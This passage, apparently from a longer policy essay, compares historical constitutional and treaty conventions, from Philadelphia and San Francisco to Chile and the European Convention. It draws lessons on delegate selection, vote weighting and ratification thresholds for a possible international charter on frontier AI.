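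Fifty states met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945 for what was legally a treaty conference. They sent 850 delegates, and every part of the UN Charter needed a two-thirds majority, according to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*.

The main quarrel was over voting in the Security Council, the body that can order sanctions or military action. The Council had eleven members, and a decision required seven votes. Except on procedural matters, those seven had to include all five permanent members (the four sponsors and France), so any one of the five could veto a decision.

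The great powers disagreed about what the veto covered. The Soviet Union wanted to be able to stop the Council from even discussing a dispute, but it gave way on 7 June with what a newspaper report, *Sudden Break*, called "almost startling" suddenness.

Smaller states had a different complaint. Many would accept a veto on the use of force, but not on conciliation, the Council's efforts to settle a dispute peacefully. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. In the cablegram *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), he told his government that this form of the veto was impossible to justify in principle, but that his side needed a two-thirds majority to change it. Ten states voted for his amendment, twenty voted against it, fifteen abstained and five were absent. Evatt interpreted this result generously, as "remarkable evidence of general approval", because Belgium, Canada, India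 and others had abstained after declaring support for his position.

In theory, the two-thirds rule gave the smaller states a way to retaliate. If all fifty delegations voted, seventeen could defeat the article that contained the veto. But this would probably have prevented the organisation from being formed, because the great powers would not have joined without the veto, and the delegates remembered how the League of Nations had failed.

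Historians differ on how much room there was to bargain over the veto. James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was nearly inevitable, because Congress insisted on one for the United States and the Soviet Union would have demanded the same. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* notes that Britain and the United States had both considered weakening or dropping the veto, but the Soviet Union objected. The two views are largely compatible, since the great powers were always likely to get a veto, but its scope was open to negotiation until the last weeks.

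The smaller states won a broad right for the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, to discuss international affairs. The Big Five were still meeting about this on 19 June, a week before the signing, according to *The San Francisco Conference* (1945), a contemporary summary. Campaign groups invited by the American government obtained a commission on human rights and a formal role for non-governmental organisations. These were real gains, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind members as the Security Council's do.

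The smaller states also wanted a chance to reopen the text. Minutes from the US State Department show that the American delegation was willing to let two-thirds of members, rather than three-quarters, call a review conference. One adviser complained that a leak had taken "the bloom" off the offer. The final Charter made it easier still to call a conference in the tenth year. But Time's *From Where to Where* (1945) pointed out that every great power would have to accept any amendment the conference produced. Unlike the Anti-Federalists of 1789, the smaller states had nothing to threaten the great powers with, and the review conference has never taken place.

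Under Article 110, the Charter would enter into force once all five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. This happened on 24 October 1945, less than four months after the signing. Under Article VII of the American Constitution, ratification by any nine states had been enough. Because Article 110 required ratification by all five permanent members, the United Nations could not start without the United States, as the League of Nations had.

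An AI charter could name the United States and China in the same way, but it would have to limit their veto. The great powers at San Francisco accepted the Charter knowing that the Council could never act against them. An AI agreement has to restrain the countries that lead in AI, so giving them a veto over enforcement would defeat its purpose. The quarrel over the veto's scope suggests a possible compromise, in which the leading countries could block new rules but not an inspection under rules they had already accepted. It is unclear whether either country would join on those terms.

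### The European Convention and its voters

The Convention on the Future of Europe took its inspiration from Philadelphia. The leaders of the European Union's member states created it in December 2001, and it sat from February 2002 to July 2003 under the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Its 105 members included 56 national parliamentarians and 28 representatives of heads of state or government, from both member states and applicant countries. Others came from the European Parliament and the European Commission, the Union's executive. This membership made it a mixture of a constitutional convention and a treaty conference.

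The convention drafted a constitution for Europe, but legally it was a treaty. Governments negotiated changes to it, and all 25 member states signed it in October 2004 and then had to ratify it. Spanish voters approved it with 77% in favour. In 2005, 55% of French voters rejected it, on a turnout of 69%, and 62% of Dutch voters did the same a few days later. Luxembourg still voted yes that summer, but six other governments cancelled planned referendums. Eighteen of the 25 states ratified the treaty, but it never took effect.

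The convention had tried to avoid the mistake made at Frankfurt by including representatives of governments and parliaments. But in France and the Netherlands the decision belonged to the voters, who had not elected the delegates and had no obvious reason to feel bound by what those delegates had agreed.

Most of the text survived anyway. A group of senior politicians under Giuliano Amato, a former vice-chairman of the convention, worked on a replacement, and governments signed the Treaty of Lisbon in December 2007. It kept the long-term president for the European Council, the strengthened foreign policy post, wider use of majority voting, legal force for the Charter of Fundamental Rights and a clause allowing states to leave. It dropped the word "constitution" and the references to a flag and an anthem, and it amended the older treaties instead of replacing them. This time the French and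 Dutch parliaments ratified without referendums. Irish voters rejected the treaty in a referendum in 2008, then approved it in a second one in 2009.

The European convention drafted rather well, and governments saved its work by changing who ratified it. The Philadelphia delegates had also changed the ratifiers, but they chose specially elected conventions, while the European governments took the decision away from voters. Governments could also ratify an AI treaty without a popular vote, though they would probably lose some public support for it.

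### What separated success from failure

Including Philadelphia, there are six cases, one of which had a failed first attempt.

| Case | Convener | Drafters | Rule for taking effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | State legislatures and Congress | Delegates chosen by state legislatures | Ratification by nine of thirteen states | All thirteen joined by 1790 |
| Frankfurt, 1848–49 | An unofficial preliminary parliament | An elected assembly | None that required the states' consent | Austria and Prussia refused, and it failed |
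| Switzerland, 1848 | The majority in the Diet | Representatives of the cantons | Votes in the cantons, with a majority treated as enough | In force in every canton |
| Australia, 1891 | Colonial governments | Delegates from colonial parliaments | Adoption by each parliament, with no timetable | Lapsed |
| Australia, 1897–1900 | Colonial parliaments, by enabling acts | Mostly elected delegates, then the premiers | Referendums, then an act of the British Parliament | All six colonies joined by 1901 |
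| San Francisco, 1945 | Four great powers | Government delegates | Ratification by five named states and most of the others | In force within four months |
| European Convention, 2002–03 | Heads of government | Parliamentarians and officials, then governments | Ratification by all 25 states | Failed in 2005, though much of it survived in the Lisbon Treaty |

Whether delegates were elected does not seem to have decided the outcome. Frankfurt's elected assembly failed, whereas government delegates wrote the UN Charter, which took effect within months. Referendums don't explain the outcome either, since voters approved the Australian constitution and blocked the European one.

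The ratification rule looks more important. All four charters that succeeded could take effect before every state had agreed. The American impost, the Swiss revision of 1832–33 and the European constitution failed because they needed unanimous consent. The Lisbon Treaty also needed it, from 27 states, and got it, so a unanimity rule makes failure more likely but not certain.

The successful charters also had either the support of the indispensable states or the means to force them to accept. The great powers wrote their own protection into the UN Charter, New South Wales extracted better terms, and the Swiss liberals defeated their opponents. Frankfurt had neither Prussia's consent nor any way to compel it. This argument could be circular, because it is easy to call a state indispensable after its refusal has caused a charter to fail. The point is useful only if such states can be identified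 beforehand, but they usually could be. Nobody in 1848 thought Germany could easily unite against the wishes of both Prussia and Austria, and everyone today regards the United States and China as essential to an agreement on frontier AI.

The two Australian attempts are the best evidence that procedure matters, because the colonies and much of the text stayed the same while the procedure changed. The comparison is still imperfect, because by the late 1890s Reid had replaced Parkes as the leading figure in New South Wales, the worst of a depression had passed, and supporters had campaigned for several more years.

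Six cases cannot support a firm rule. Even if only four yes-or-no factors mattered (whether voters elect the delegates, whether the rule requires unanimity, whether a war has just ended, and whether the strongest states agree beforehand), they could combine in sixteen ways, so at least ten combinations have no example here. The cases are also not independent, since the Swiss borrowed from the American Senate, the Australians studied earlier federations, and the European Convention looked back to Philadelphia. Finally, failed attempts that have been forgotten are less likely to appear on the list.

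Most of these states also had more in common than the United States and China do. The Americans and Australians each shared a language and recent British rule, and the Swiss cantons had belonged to a confederation for centuries. Of the six, only San Francisco brought in rival great powers from opposing political systems. Those powers had just fought a war on the same side, and each obtained a veto that left it free to ignore the Security Council when its own conduct was in question.

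## Who would choose the delegates, and how would votes count?

Separate states have written successful charters with elected delegates in some cases and appointed delegates in others, so history doesn't settle how to choose delegates for an AI convention. The choice affects who would accept the text and whether China, which has no competitive national elections, would take part.

### Governments and legislatures

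Governments would most readily accept delegates they had appointed themselves, and China could join on the same terms as every other country. Each government could instruct its delegates and replace any who disobeyed, so the final text would be unlikely to surprise it. But governments would be setting their own limits, so the public would have little reason to trust the result.

If legislatures chose the delegates, opposition parties would take part in the work. This matters most in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A delegation that included senators from both parties would know early what the Senate would reject. China's National People's Congress could also vote on a delegation, but the Communist Party controls it, so in practice the government would still choose the delegates. A legislature can give its delegates binding instructions, as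 Delaware's did in 1787, and the law that creates the delegation can allow delegates to be recalled.

### Popular election

Elected delegates have the best claim to speak for the public. They usually vote as they think best, and a convention that lasts only months leaves voters little time to recall them. China would almost certainly refuse to hold such an election. Even in democracies, electing delegates does not guarantee that anyone will accept what they write.

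Chile's convention grew out of protests that began in October 2019 over a subway fare increase of about four US cents. A year later, 78% of voters asked for a new constitution. Larrain, Negretto and Voigt (2023) explain in *How not to write a constitution* that the election rules let independents run on their own lists, required a balance of men and women, and reserved 17 of the 155 seats for indigenous peoples. The convention elected in May 2021 was socially diverse, and 104 of its members belonged to no party.

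The convention was politically lopsided. Voting was voluntary, only 41.5% of the electorate took part, and the main right-wing coalition won 37 seats, short of the 52 it needed to block a proposal under the convention's two-thirds rule. Six months later, parties of the right won 43.9% of the seats in the lower house of Congress. The delegates could write a constitution without the right's support, but getting it ratified was harder because voting in the final referendum was compulsory.

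The procedure made things worse. Committees passed proposals by simple majority, and the public could watch live as they approved radical ones that had no chance of winning two-thirds in the full convention. Average support in the polls fell from 56% in January 2022 to 35% by May, and in September 62% of voters rejected the text. Ginsburg and Álvarez, in *It's the procedures, stupid*, also blame the decision-making rules, though they think some other procedures improved representation and debate.

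Chile tried again in 2023. Left-wing parties nominated half of an expert commission and right-wing parties the other half. According to *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile* (Soto, 2023), all its members, from the far-right Republican Party to the Communists, agreed on a draft. An elected council of 50 then took over. The Republicans held 22 of its seats, the centre-right eventually sided with them, and the council discarded the experts' draft. In December, 55.8% of voters rejected the council's replacement.

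Soto was the commission's vice-president, so he has some reason to prefer its draft, and nobody knows whether voters would have accepted it. He also blames fatigue after a decade of constitutional argument. But both failed texts came from elected bodies in which one political side could outvote the other, and the outvoted side then campaigned against the text. An AI convention elected just after a serious accident could easily repeat the mistake by writing strict rules that a calmer electorate would reject.

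After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, voters chose 25 people from 522 candidates to revise the constitution. In January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, such as ballots that officials could have traced to voters. Parliament then appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council. All but one accepted, and the candidate who had come 26th took the empty seat.

The council decided to write a whole new constitution and finished it in four months. It published drafts every week and received 323 formal proposals from the public, according to nordics.info's *Iceland’s Constitutional Revision and the “New Constitution”*. The members approved the final text unanimously. Roughly half of eligible voters took part in an advisory referendum in October 2012, and about two-thirds of them wanted the text as the basis for a new constitution. Parliament never voted on adopting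 it, and the government that had supported it lost its majority in 2013.

Ólafsson (2025), in *Constitutional Reform Revisited*, blames both parliament and the council. Parliament gave the council only vague guidelines and made no plan for handling its draft. The council avoided contact with parliament and acted as though it represented the nation directly, although legally parliament had appointed it to propose a bill. Other writers blame the fishing industry, which had reason to dislike a clause making natural resources national property. Ólafsson replies that the debate never got far enough for clear opposition to particular articles to emerge. The industry may still have lobbied in private, but his criticism of the procedure would hold even if it did. The Australian colonies had avoided this procedural problem in the 1890s by legislating for the final vote before they elected any delegates.

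### Does public participation help?

Two failures can't show that public participation is useless, and one large statistical study suggests that it helps. In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) examined 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They scored participation at three stages: drafting (including the choice of drafters), debate and ratification. Each stage got 0 if a small elite controlled it, 1 for a mixture and 2 if the public had real influence, for a total between 0 and 6. They then compared the totals with measures of democracy over roughly the next ten years, controlling for earlier democracy, income, foreign aid, ethnic diversity and other factors.

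Each extra point of participation was associated with a rise of 1.2 to 1.7 points on a democracy scale from −10 to +10. Participation mattered most in drafting. Countries that opened drafting to the public scored 2.2 points higher in the first three years than countries where an elite controlled it, and 3.2 points higher in the next three. Participation in debate made no statistically significant difference, and participation in ratification made a significant difference in only one of six tests. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi later extended the data to 2014 in *Constituents Before Assembly* and called the decisive early period the "convening stage".

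The result is weaker than it looks. Only 17 of the 138 constitutions had open drafting, and the main tests used between 63 and 78 of the 138. Drafting counted as open if voters freely elected the drafters, if civil society had systematic input or if the process was very transparent, so the results don't show which of these helped. Countries that open up their drafting may also have already been becoming more democratic. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to address this by using general strikes to predict participation, assuming that strikes affect later democracy only through the way the constitution is made. That assumption is hard to believe, since a general strike can bring down a government by itself.

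The study also counted only constitutions that took effect, in countries with at least 500,000 people. It would have left out Iceland because of its size and both of Chile's drafts because they never took effect. Participation might improve the constitutions that take effect while making others more likely to fail, and the study could not detect that tradeoff.

Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) reached a rival conclusion in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, using data from 1900 to 2015. They found that new constitutions strengthen liberal democracy when political elites with different bases of support agree on them, because each side wants protection in case the other holds power. The benefit is larger in the short term, before the balance between the parties shifts. Eisenstadt moved some way towards this view in *Being There Is Half the Battle*, finding that constitutions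 that included many groups improved democracy even when few ordinary people took part, as in Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014.

None of these studies measured whether states obey an international charter, but the problem for AI is closer to striking a bargain between powers that distrust each other than to securing mass participation. If the United States and China have not agreed, open drafting elsewhere won't make up for it.

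### Sortition

Landemore and Tang would choose the drafters by lottery. Noema's *Lessons From Chile* recommends the same for Chile, arguing that a random sample would resemble the public more closely than either elected body did. That is a fair explanation of what went wrong, but Chile has not tried choosing drafters by lottery.

The best-known official cross-border experiment is the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which included four panels of 200 randomly chosen EU citizens. The panels showed that people from 27 countries, working in 24 languages, can agree on recommendations, but they only advised, and their members already shared a parliament and a body of law. *Citizen deliberation and constitutional change* observes that few studies have thoroughly compared citizens' role in constitutional reform. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September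 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. Patel and Wilson, who helped to set it up, planned for it to take up AI in early 2026 (*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025).

Nobody can instruct or recall members chosen by lottery, which protects them from lobbying by their own governments but also makes them accountable to nobody. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. The United States Senate seems very unlikely to accept binding limits on American companies from a body with four American members, and the Chinese government would be no more willing to accept the judgement of 17 Chinese citizens it had not picked.

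An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a more general case against relying on such assemblies. It argues that people accept political defeats because they belong to parties, unions and movements that expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time. An assembly that meets once and disbands offers no later chance to bargain, and it leaves out the organised groups whose cooperation makes a compromise last.

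A global assembly would also depend heavily on translation and summaries. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate together, but warns that its summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and favour the views of majority-language speakers. These faults are tolerable if the assembly only advises, because delegates can check its advice and ignore it. An advisory assembly could usefully tell delegates what risks the public is willing to run, or later judge whether the new institution had kept to its purpose.

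### Companies and experts

A convention on AI would need people who know how developers train and test their systems, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. Those companies would gladly accept a text they helped write, but few others would accept it. A company can also instruct its representative or replace them at any time. Chinese companies could send representatives too, but those representatives would be unlikely to contradict their government.

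The Knight essay describes how doctors and scientists, who at first dominated the design of an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, had to share control with patients and donor families. The groups eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept. The process took ten years, which is much too long for frontier AI, but it suggests that affected groups can contribute to a technical decision.

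Chile's expert commission gives more reason to think delegates could work quickly. Soto says its members could compromise only because they did much of the negotiating in private. However, they were experts nominated by political parties that could speak for many voters. AI companies have no comparable following. The safest arrangement would give the companies a right to submit evidence and answer questions, but no vote.

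### Mixed delegations

The Australian colonies did not all choose their delegates the same way, and countries at an AI convention would not have to either. The United States could elect its delegates, for example, while China appointed its own.

This would create an imbalance if delegates voted individually. Suppose each country had 20 delegates. China's would follow instructions and all vote the same way. If the Americans voted freely and split 12 to 8, their net influence would be only four votes. Giving each delegation a single vote, as the states did at Philadelphia, removes the advantage of voting as a bloc, but the convention must then decide how much each country's vote should count.

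### Penrose's square-root rule

The obvious choices are one vote for each country or votes in proportion to population. Lionel Penrose proposed something in between for the United Nations General Assembly in 1946, when he and many others hoped it would grow into a kind of world government. His rule, which gives each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population, is meant to give every citizen in the world the same influence.

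Suppose a country holds a national vote in which each of *N* voters chooses yes or no by tossing a fair coin. One further voter decides the result only if the others split evenly. For a large electorate, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(π*N*)), which is 8% for 100 voters and 0.8% for 10,000. The chance falls as 1/√*N*, so making the electorate a hundred times larger makes each voter's chance of deciding the result ten times smaller.

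The country then casts its vote in the convention. If there are many members and none is dominant, the chance that this vote decides the outcome is roughly proportional to its weight, *w*. A citizen's influence on the convention is the product of the two chances, so it is proportional to *w*/√*N* and is the same in every country if *w* is proportional to √*N*. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so it would get about twice the weight.

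The weak point is the assumption that people vote like coin tosses. In a country with a million voters, that would put nearly every result within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Real elections vary much more, even in large countries. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, examined American and European elections and found that a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly as 1/*N*. If so, the fair weight is proportional to population, and square roots give people in large countries too little weight. Maaser and Napel (2007), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, still found support for square roots in simulations where each representative takes the position of the country's median voter. The fair rule depends on how independently people vote, and Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated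 voting*, examine what happens when votes are correlated.

A bigger problem for an AI convention is that the argument for square-root weights assumes citizens decide how their country votes. Where a government decides without competitive elections, an ordinary citizen has almost no influence whatever the country's weight, and a larger population just gives the government more votes. Square-root weights might still be a reasonable compromise between large and small states, but they would not give Chinese and American citizens equal influence.

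Politicians have shown little interest in the square-root rule. According to Machover's *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (2007), Sweden proposed a rough version for the EU before its December 2000 summit and Poland argued insistently for one in 2007, but neither won much support. Machover favours the rule but thinks the square root would puzzle most people.

### What each rule would do

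Suppose a small convention has six members: the United States, China, India, the EU voting as one, Kenya and Singapore. The table uses rounded population and GDP figures for about 2025. There is no agreed count of each country's compute, so the last column is a guess for illustration.

| Member | People (millions) | GDP ($ trillion) | Equal votes | By population | By square root | By GDP | By compute (assumed) |
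|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 30.6 | 16.7% | 9.2% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 75% |
| China | 1,410 | 19.4 | 16.7% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 15% |
| India | 1,450 | 4.1 | 16.7% | 39.1% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 3% |
| EU | 450 | 21.1 | 16.7% | 12.1% | 16.9% | 27.8% | 6% |
| Kenya | 56 | 0.14 | 16.7% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Singapore | 6 | 0.57 | 16.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1% |

If adopting a text takes two-thirds of the votes, these are the smallest coalitions that could do it:

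| Rule | Coalitions that reach two-thirds | Who could block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Any four members | Nobody |
| Population | China and India | China or India |
| Square root | China and India with the US or the EU; China, India, Kenya and Singapore; the US, the EU and Kenya with China or India | Nobody |
| GDP | The US and the EU; the US, China and India; the US, China, Kenya and Singapore | The US |
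| Compute | The US | The US |

If every member had an equal vote, the other four could adopt a text over the objections of both the United States and China. But those are the two countries the other members need most, and either could refuse to ratify. Weighting votes by population would be worse for the United States. China and India together would have enough votes to adopt a text, and nothing could pass without both, so the American vote, 9% of the total, could never change a result.

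Weighting votes by GDP would give the United States a veto but would not give China one. The outcome would also depend on exchange rates, because the United States and China would together hold 65.9% of the votes, just short of the threshold. Compute tracks power over frontier AI most closely, but weighting votes by it would let the United States write the text alone. It would also give countries more votes for building more data centres, even though the agreement is meant to restrain a race.

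Square-root weighting spreads power more widely. No member could block a text alone, but the United States and China could do so together. In such a small group, power doesn't closely match weight. Across all possible combinations of yes and no votes, Kenya has about 11% of the decisive votes but 6% of the weight. The method works better with 15 or more members. For the EU's 27, Machover found that the threshold could be anywhere from about 55% to 69% without much affecting how well power matches weight.

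### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. Most decisions in the EU's Council need 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. This prevents small states from outvoting most of the people and a few large states from outvoting most of the members. The rule is easier to explain than a square-root rule, and both groups can see how it protects them.

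In the six-member convention, requiring four members and two-thirds of the population would still let China, India, Kenya and Singapore overrule the United States and the EU. Requiring two-thirds of both population and GDP would give the United States, China and India a veto each, and let those three adopt a text on their own. If the rule also required at least four members, they would need the support of the EU or one of the small states. This combined rule comes fairly close to what an AI agreement needs, though India would gain a veto because of its population rather than its role in frontier AI.

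Those vetoes disappear as the convention grows. If every country took part, China would have about 17% of the population and the United States about 26% of GDP, so neither could block a two-thirds majority alone by either measure. Together they would have about 43% of GDP, enough to block a text. The United States and the EU could also block one with about 44% of GDP, as could China and India with just over a third of the population.

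## How should ratification be set?

Any country outvoted at the convention can still refuse to ratify, so the ratification threshold matters more to the United States and China than their share of the votes during drafting. If the threshold is too high, one reluctant state can block the charter, but if it is too low, the charter may take effect without the countries that develop frontier AI.

### The arithmetic of holdouts

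Suppose thirteen states are considering a charter and each is 90% likely to ratify, whatever the others do. The chance that all thirteen ratify is 0.9^13, or about 25%. The chance that at least nine ratify is about 99%, which is the sum of the chances of zero, one, two, three and four refusals (25.4%, 36.7%, 24.5%, 10.0% and 2.8%).

| Each state's chance of ratifying | All thirteen ratify | At least nine ratify |
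|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 25% | 99% |
| 80% | 5% | 90% |
| 70% | 1% | 65% |

Unanimity gets harder as the group grows. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to ratify and each was 99% likely to, the chance of success would be only 14%.

These figures hold only if states decide independently, which is unrealistic because governments watch one another and react to the same events. Suppose there is an 80% chance of an alarming accident that makes each of the thirteen states 99% likely to ratify, and a 20% chance of no accident, which leaves each only 54% likely to ratify. Each state is still 90% likely to ratify overall. But because the states now tend to accept or refuse together, the chance of unanimity rises from 25% to 70%, while the chance of at least nine ratifications falls from 99% to 84%.

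The threshold also affects how states behave. A state whose consent is essential can ask for something in return, as New York did over the impost in 1786. In 1788 New York had less to bargain with, because ten states had already ratified the Constitution and could carry on without it, and it dropped the idea of ratifying conditionally.

### Why counting states is not enough

Many treaties require a certain number of ratifications. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed 60. According to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*, Morocco and Sierra Leone took it past that number in September 2025, allowing it to enter into force in January 2026. The United States has not joined, and a spokesman argued at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on November 25, 2026, that it therefore had no say in where the treaty's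 secretariat should be.

A conservation treaty can do some good without the United States, because a marine reserve protects fish from the fleets of every country that has joined. But an agreement on frontier AI would do little if it restrained only sixty countries that train no frontier models.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and at least three must come from the organisation's own members. The European Union's ratification of May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino are members and, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, have signed. If those three and Uruguay also ratified, the convention would take effect without the United States, Britain or Japan.

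### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded a rival body with an even lower threshold, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, they included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that at least eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. Georgia, which signed on 31 July, has also signed the Council of Europe's convention.

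Under Article 15, the WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras worries about how such a small organisation would vote. WAICO's Council tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend.

Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.3, so the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes, which is less than half the membership. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but that is only 65% of 20.

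He also warns that if only three states had joined, two would make a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. But two-thirds of two votes is 1.3, so both members would have to vote in favour. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained and the Council followed the usual practice of not counting abstentions as votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum | Votes needed if everyone attends |
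|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The voting rule is less alarming than Magliveras suggests, but he is right that starting with three members is risky, because those three could make decisions that affect everyone who joins later. The agreement was open for signature only until 31 July, according to the Georgian Foreign Ministry's *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement*. States that did not sign by then must apply to join and be approved by the Council. The Council also decides what each member pays and adopts the financial regulations. With three members, any two could decide all of this over the third's objection. China wants a large membership and so has little reason to abuse its position, but the drafters could have removed the risk by letting the Council make only temporary decisions until, say, fifteen states had joined.

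The agreement may enter into force soon. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the decision at its regular press conference on 9 November and put the number of founding members at 38. Later that month, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), the Russian government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so one more state would probably be enough to bring the agreement into force.

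A threshold of three is reasonable for what WAICO does. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and the organisation's functions include matching supply with demand among its members, building their technical skills, coordinating standards and encouraging open-source development. Members give up little by joining early and may get help in return. A charter that restrained frontier AI would put its first members at a disadvantage, because they would have to slow down while everyone else carried on.

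### Naming states and weighting them

If an agreement needs certain countries to work, its drafters can require those countries by name to ratify it before it takes effect, as the UN Charter did with the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

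Thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each of the 44 had been 98% likely to ratify, the chance of all of them ratifying would have been only 41%. The drafters had good reason to want every state that might test a weapon to join, but they also gave a veto to dozens of governments that were unlikely ever to test one.

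Climate negotiators weighted countries by their emissions instead of naming the ones that had to ratify. The Paris Agreement of 2015 needed ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. China accounted for about 20% and the United States for about 18%, so the agreement could in theory have taken effect without either of them. Both joined in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force two months later.

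A weighted threshold can also create a veto that nobody intended. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others could reach 64% with Russia but only 47% without it. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, and in the meantime it secured the European Union's support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

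The table shows how long several agreements took to enter into force after negotiators had settled the text.

| Agreement | Threshold | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | Five named states and a majority of the other signatories | 4 months |
| US Constitution, 1787 | Nine of thirteen states | 9 months, to the ninth ratification |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | 11 months |
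| Treaty of Lisbon, 2007 | All 27 EU members | 24 months |
| High Seas Treaty, 2023 | 60 states | 31 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions | 86 months |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 1969 | 35 states | 128 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Five ratifications, three from members | Not in force after more than two years |
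| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The number of ratifications required explains little about how quickly an agreement takes effect. The Paris Agreement got 55 in less than a year, while the Council of Europe's AI convention has not got five in more than two years. Governments move quickly when they want an agreement and it requires little of them at first. Under the Paris Agreement, each country set its own emissions target, so it was much easier to ratify than a charter requiring countries to stop training their best models would be.

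### A threshold based on compute

For frontier AI, the obvious choice is to weight ratifications by compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Suppose a country has a share *s* of the world's compute, and the charter takes effect once countries with a combined share of *T* have ratified. The other countries have a combined share of 1 − *s*, so if *T* is greater than 1 − *s*, the charter cannot take effect without that country.

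The rough guesses here are the same as in the six-member convention: 75% for the United States, 15% for China, 6% for the EU, 3% for India and 1% for Singapore. The United States is then indispensable at any threshold above 25%, but China only above 85%.

| Share of compute required | Who is indispensable | Smallest group that could start the charter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nobody | The United States |
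| 65% | The United States | The United States |
| 90% | The United States and China | The United States and China |
| 95% | The United States, China and the EU | The United States, China and the EU |

The American result would hold even if the guesses were far off, because at a threshold of 65% the United States is indispensable as long as it has more than 35% of the world's compute. The Chinese result is fragile. At a threshold of 90%, China would lose its veto if its share fell from 15% to 9%.

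Guerreschi and Savio proposed a threshold of 65% of the participating states, which means five of seven or 65 of a hundred. With a hundred participants, the 65 could exclude both the United States and China, and on the figures above, the other 98 together would have no more than 10% of the world's compute. A threshold of 65% of compute would require the United States to ratify but not China, and American ratification alone would be enough to start the charter. A threshold of 65% of both states and compute would still not require China to ratify.

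Compute is also hard to measure. An American company may own a data centre in the Gulf and rent it to a customer in Asia, so the drafters would have to decide which country it counts towards. A government might hide data centres to avoid an inspection or exaggerate its capacity to gain a veto. If the shares were recalculated every year, a country could gain a veto by building more data centres while the others were still ratifying. The Paris negotiators limited this problem by using emissions figures that countries had reported by the day they adopted the text.

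It would be simpler to require ratification by the United States, China and perhaps ten other states, without saying which ten. The agreement should name only those two countries. If each is 70% likely to ratify and they decide independently, the chance that both ratify is 49%. Naming eight more countries, each 90% likely to ratify, would cut the chance that every named country ratifies to 21%.

Naming both countries also makes it safer for either to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each country gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. If the charter restrains nobody until both have ratified, a country that ratifies first doesn't have to slow down alone. Should the other refuse, both race and each gets 2, the same as if neither had ratified. If both ratify, each gets 3. So ratifying can't leave either country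 worse off.

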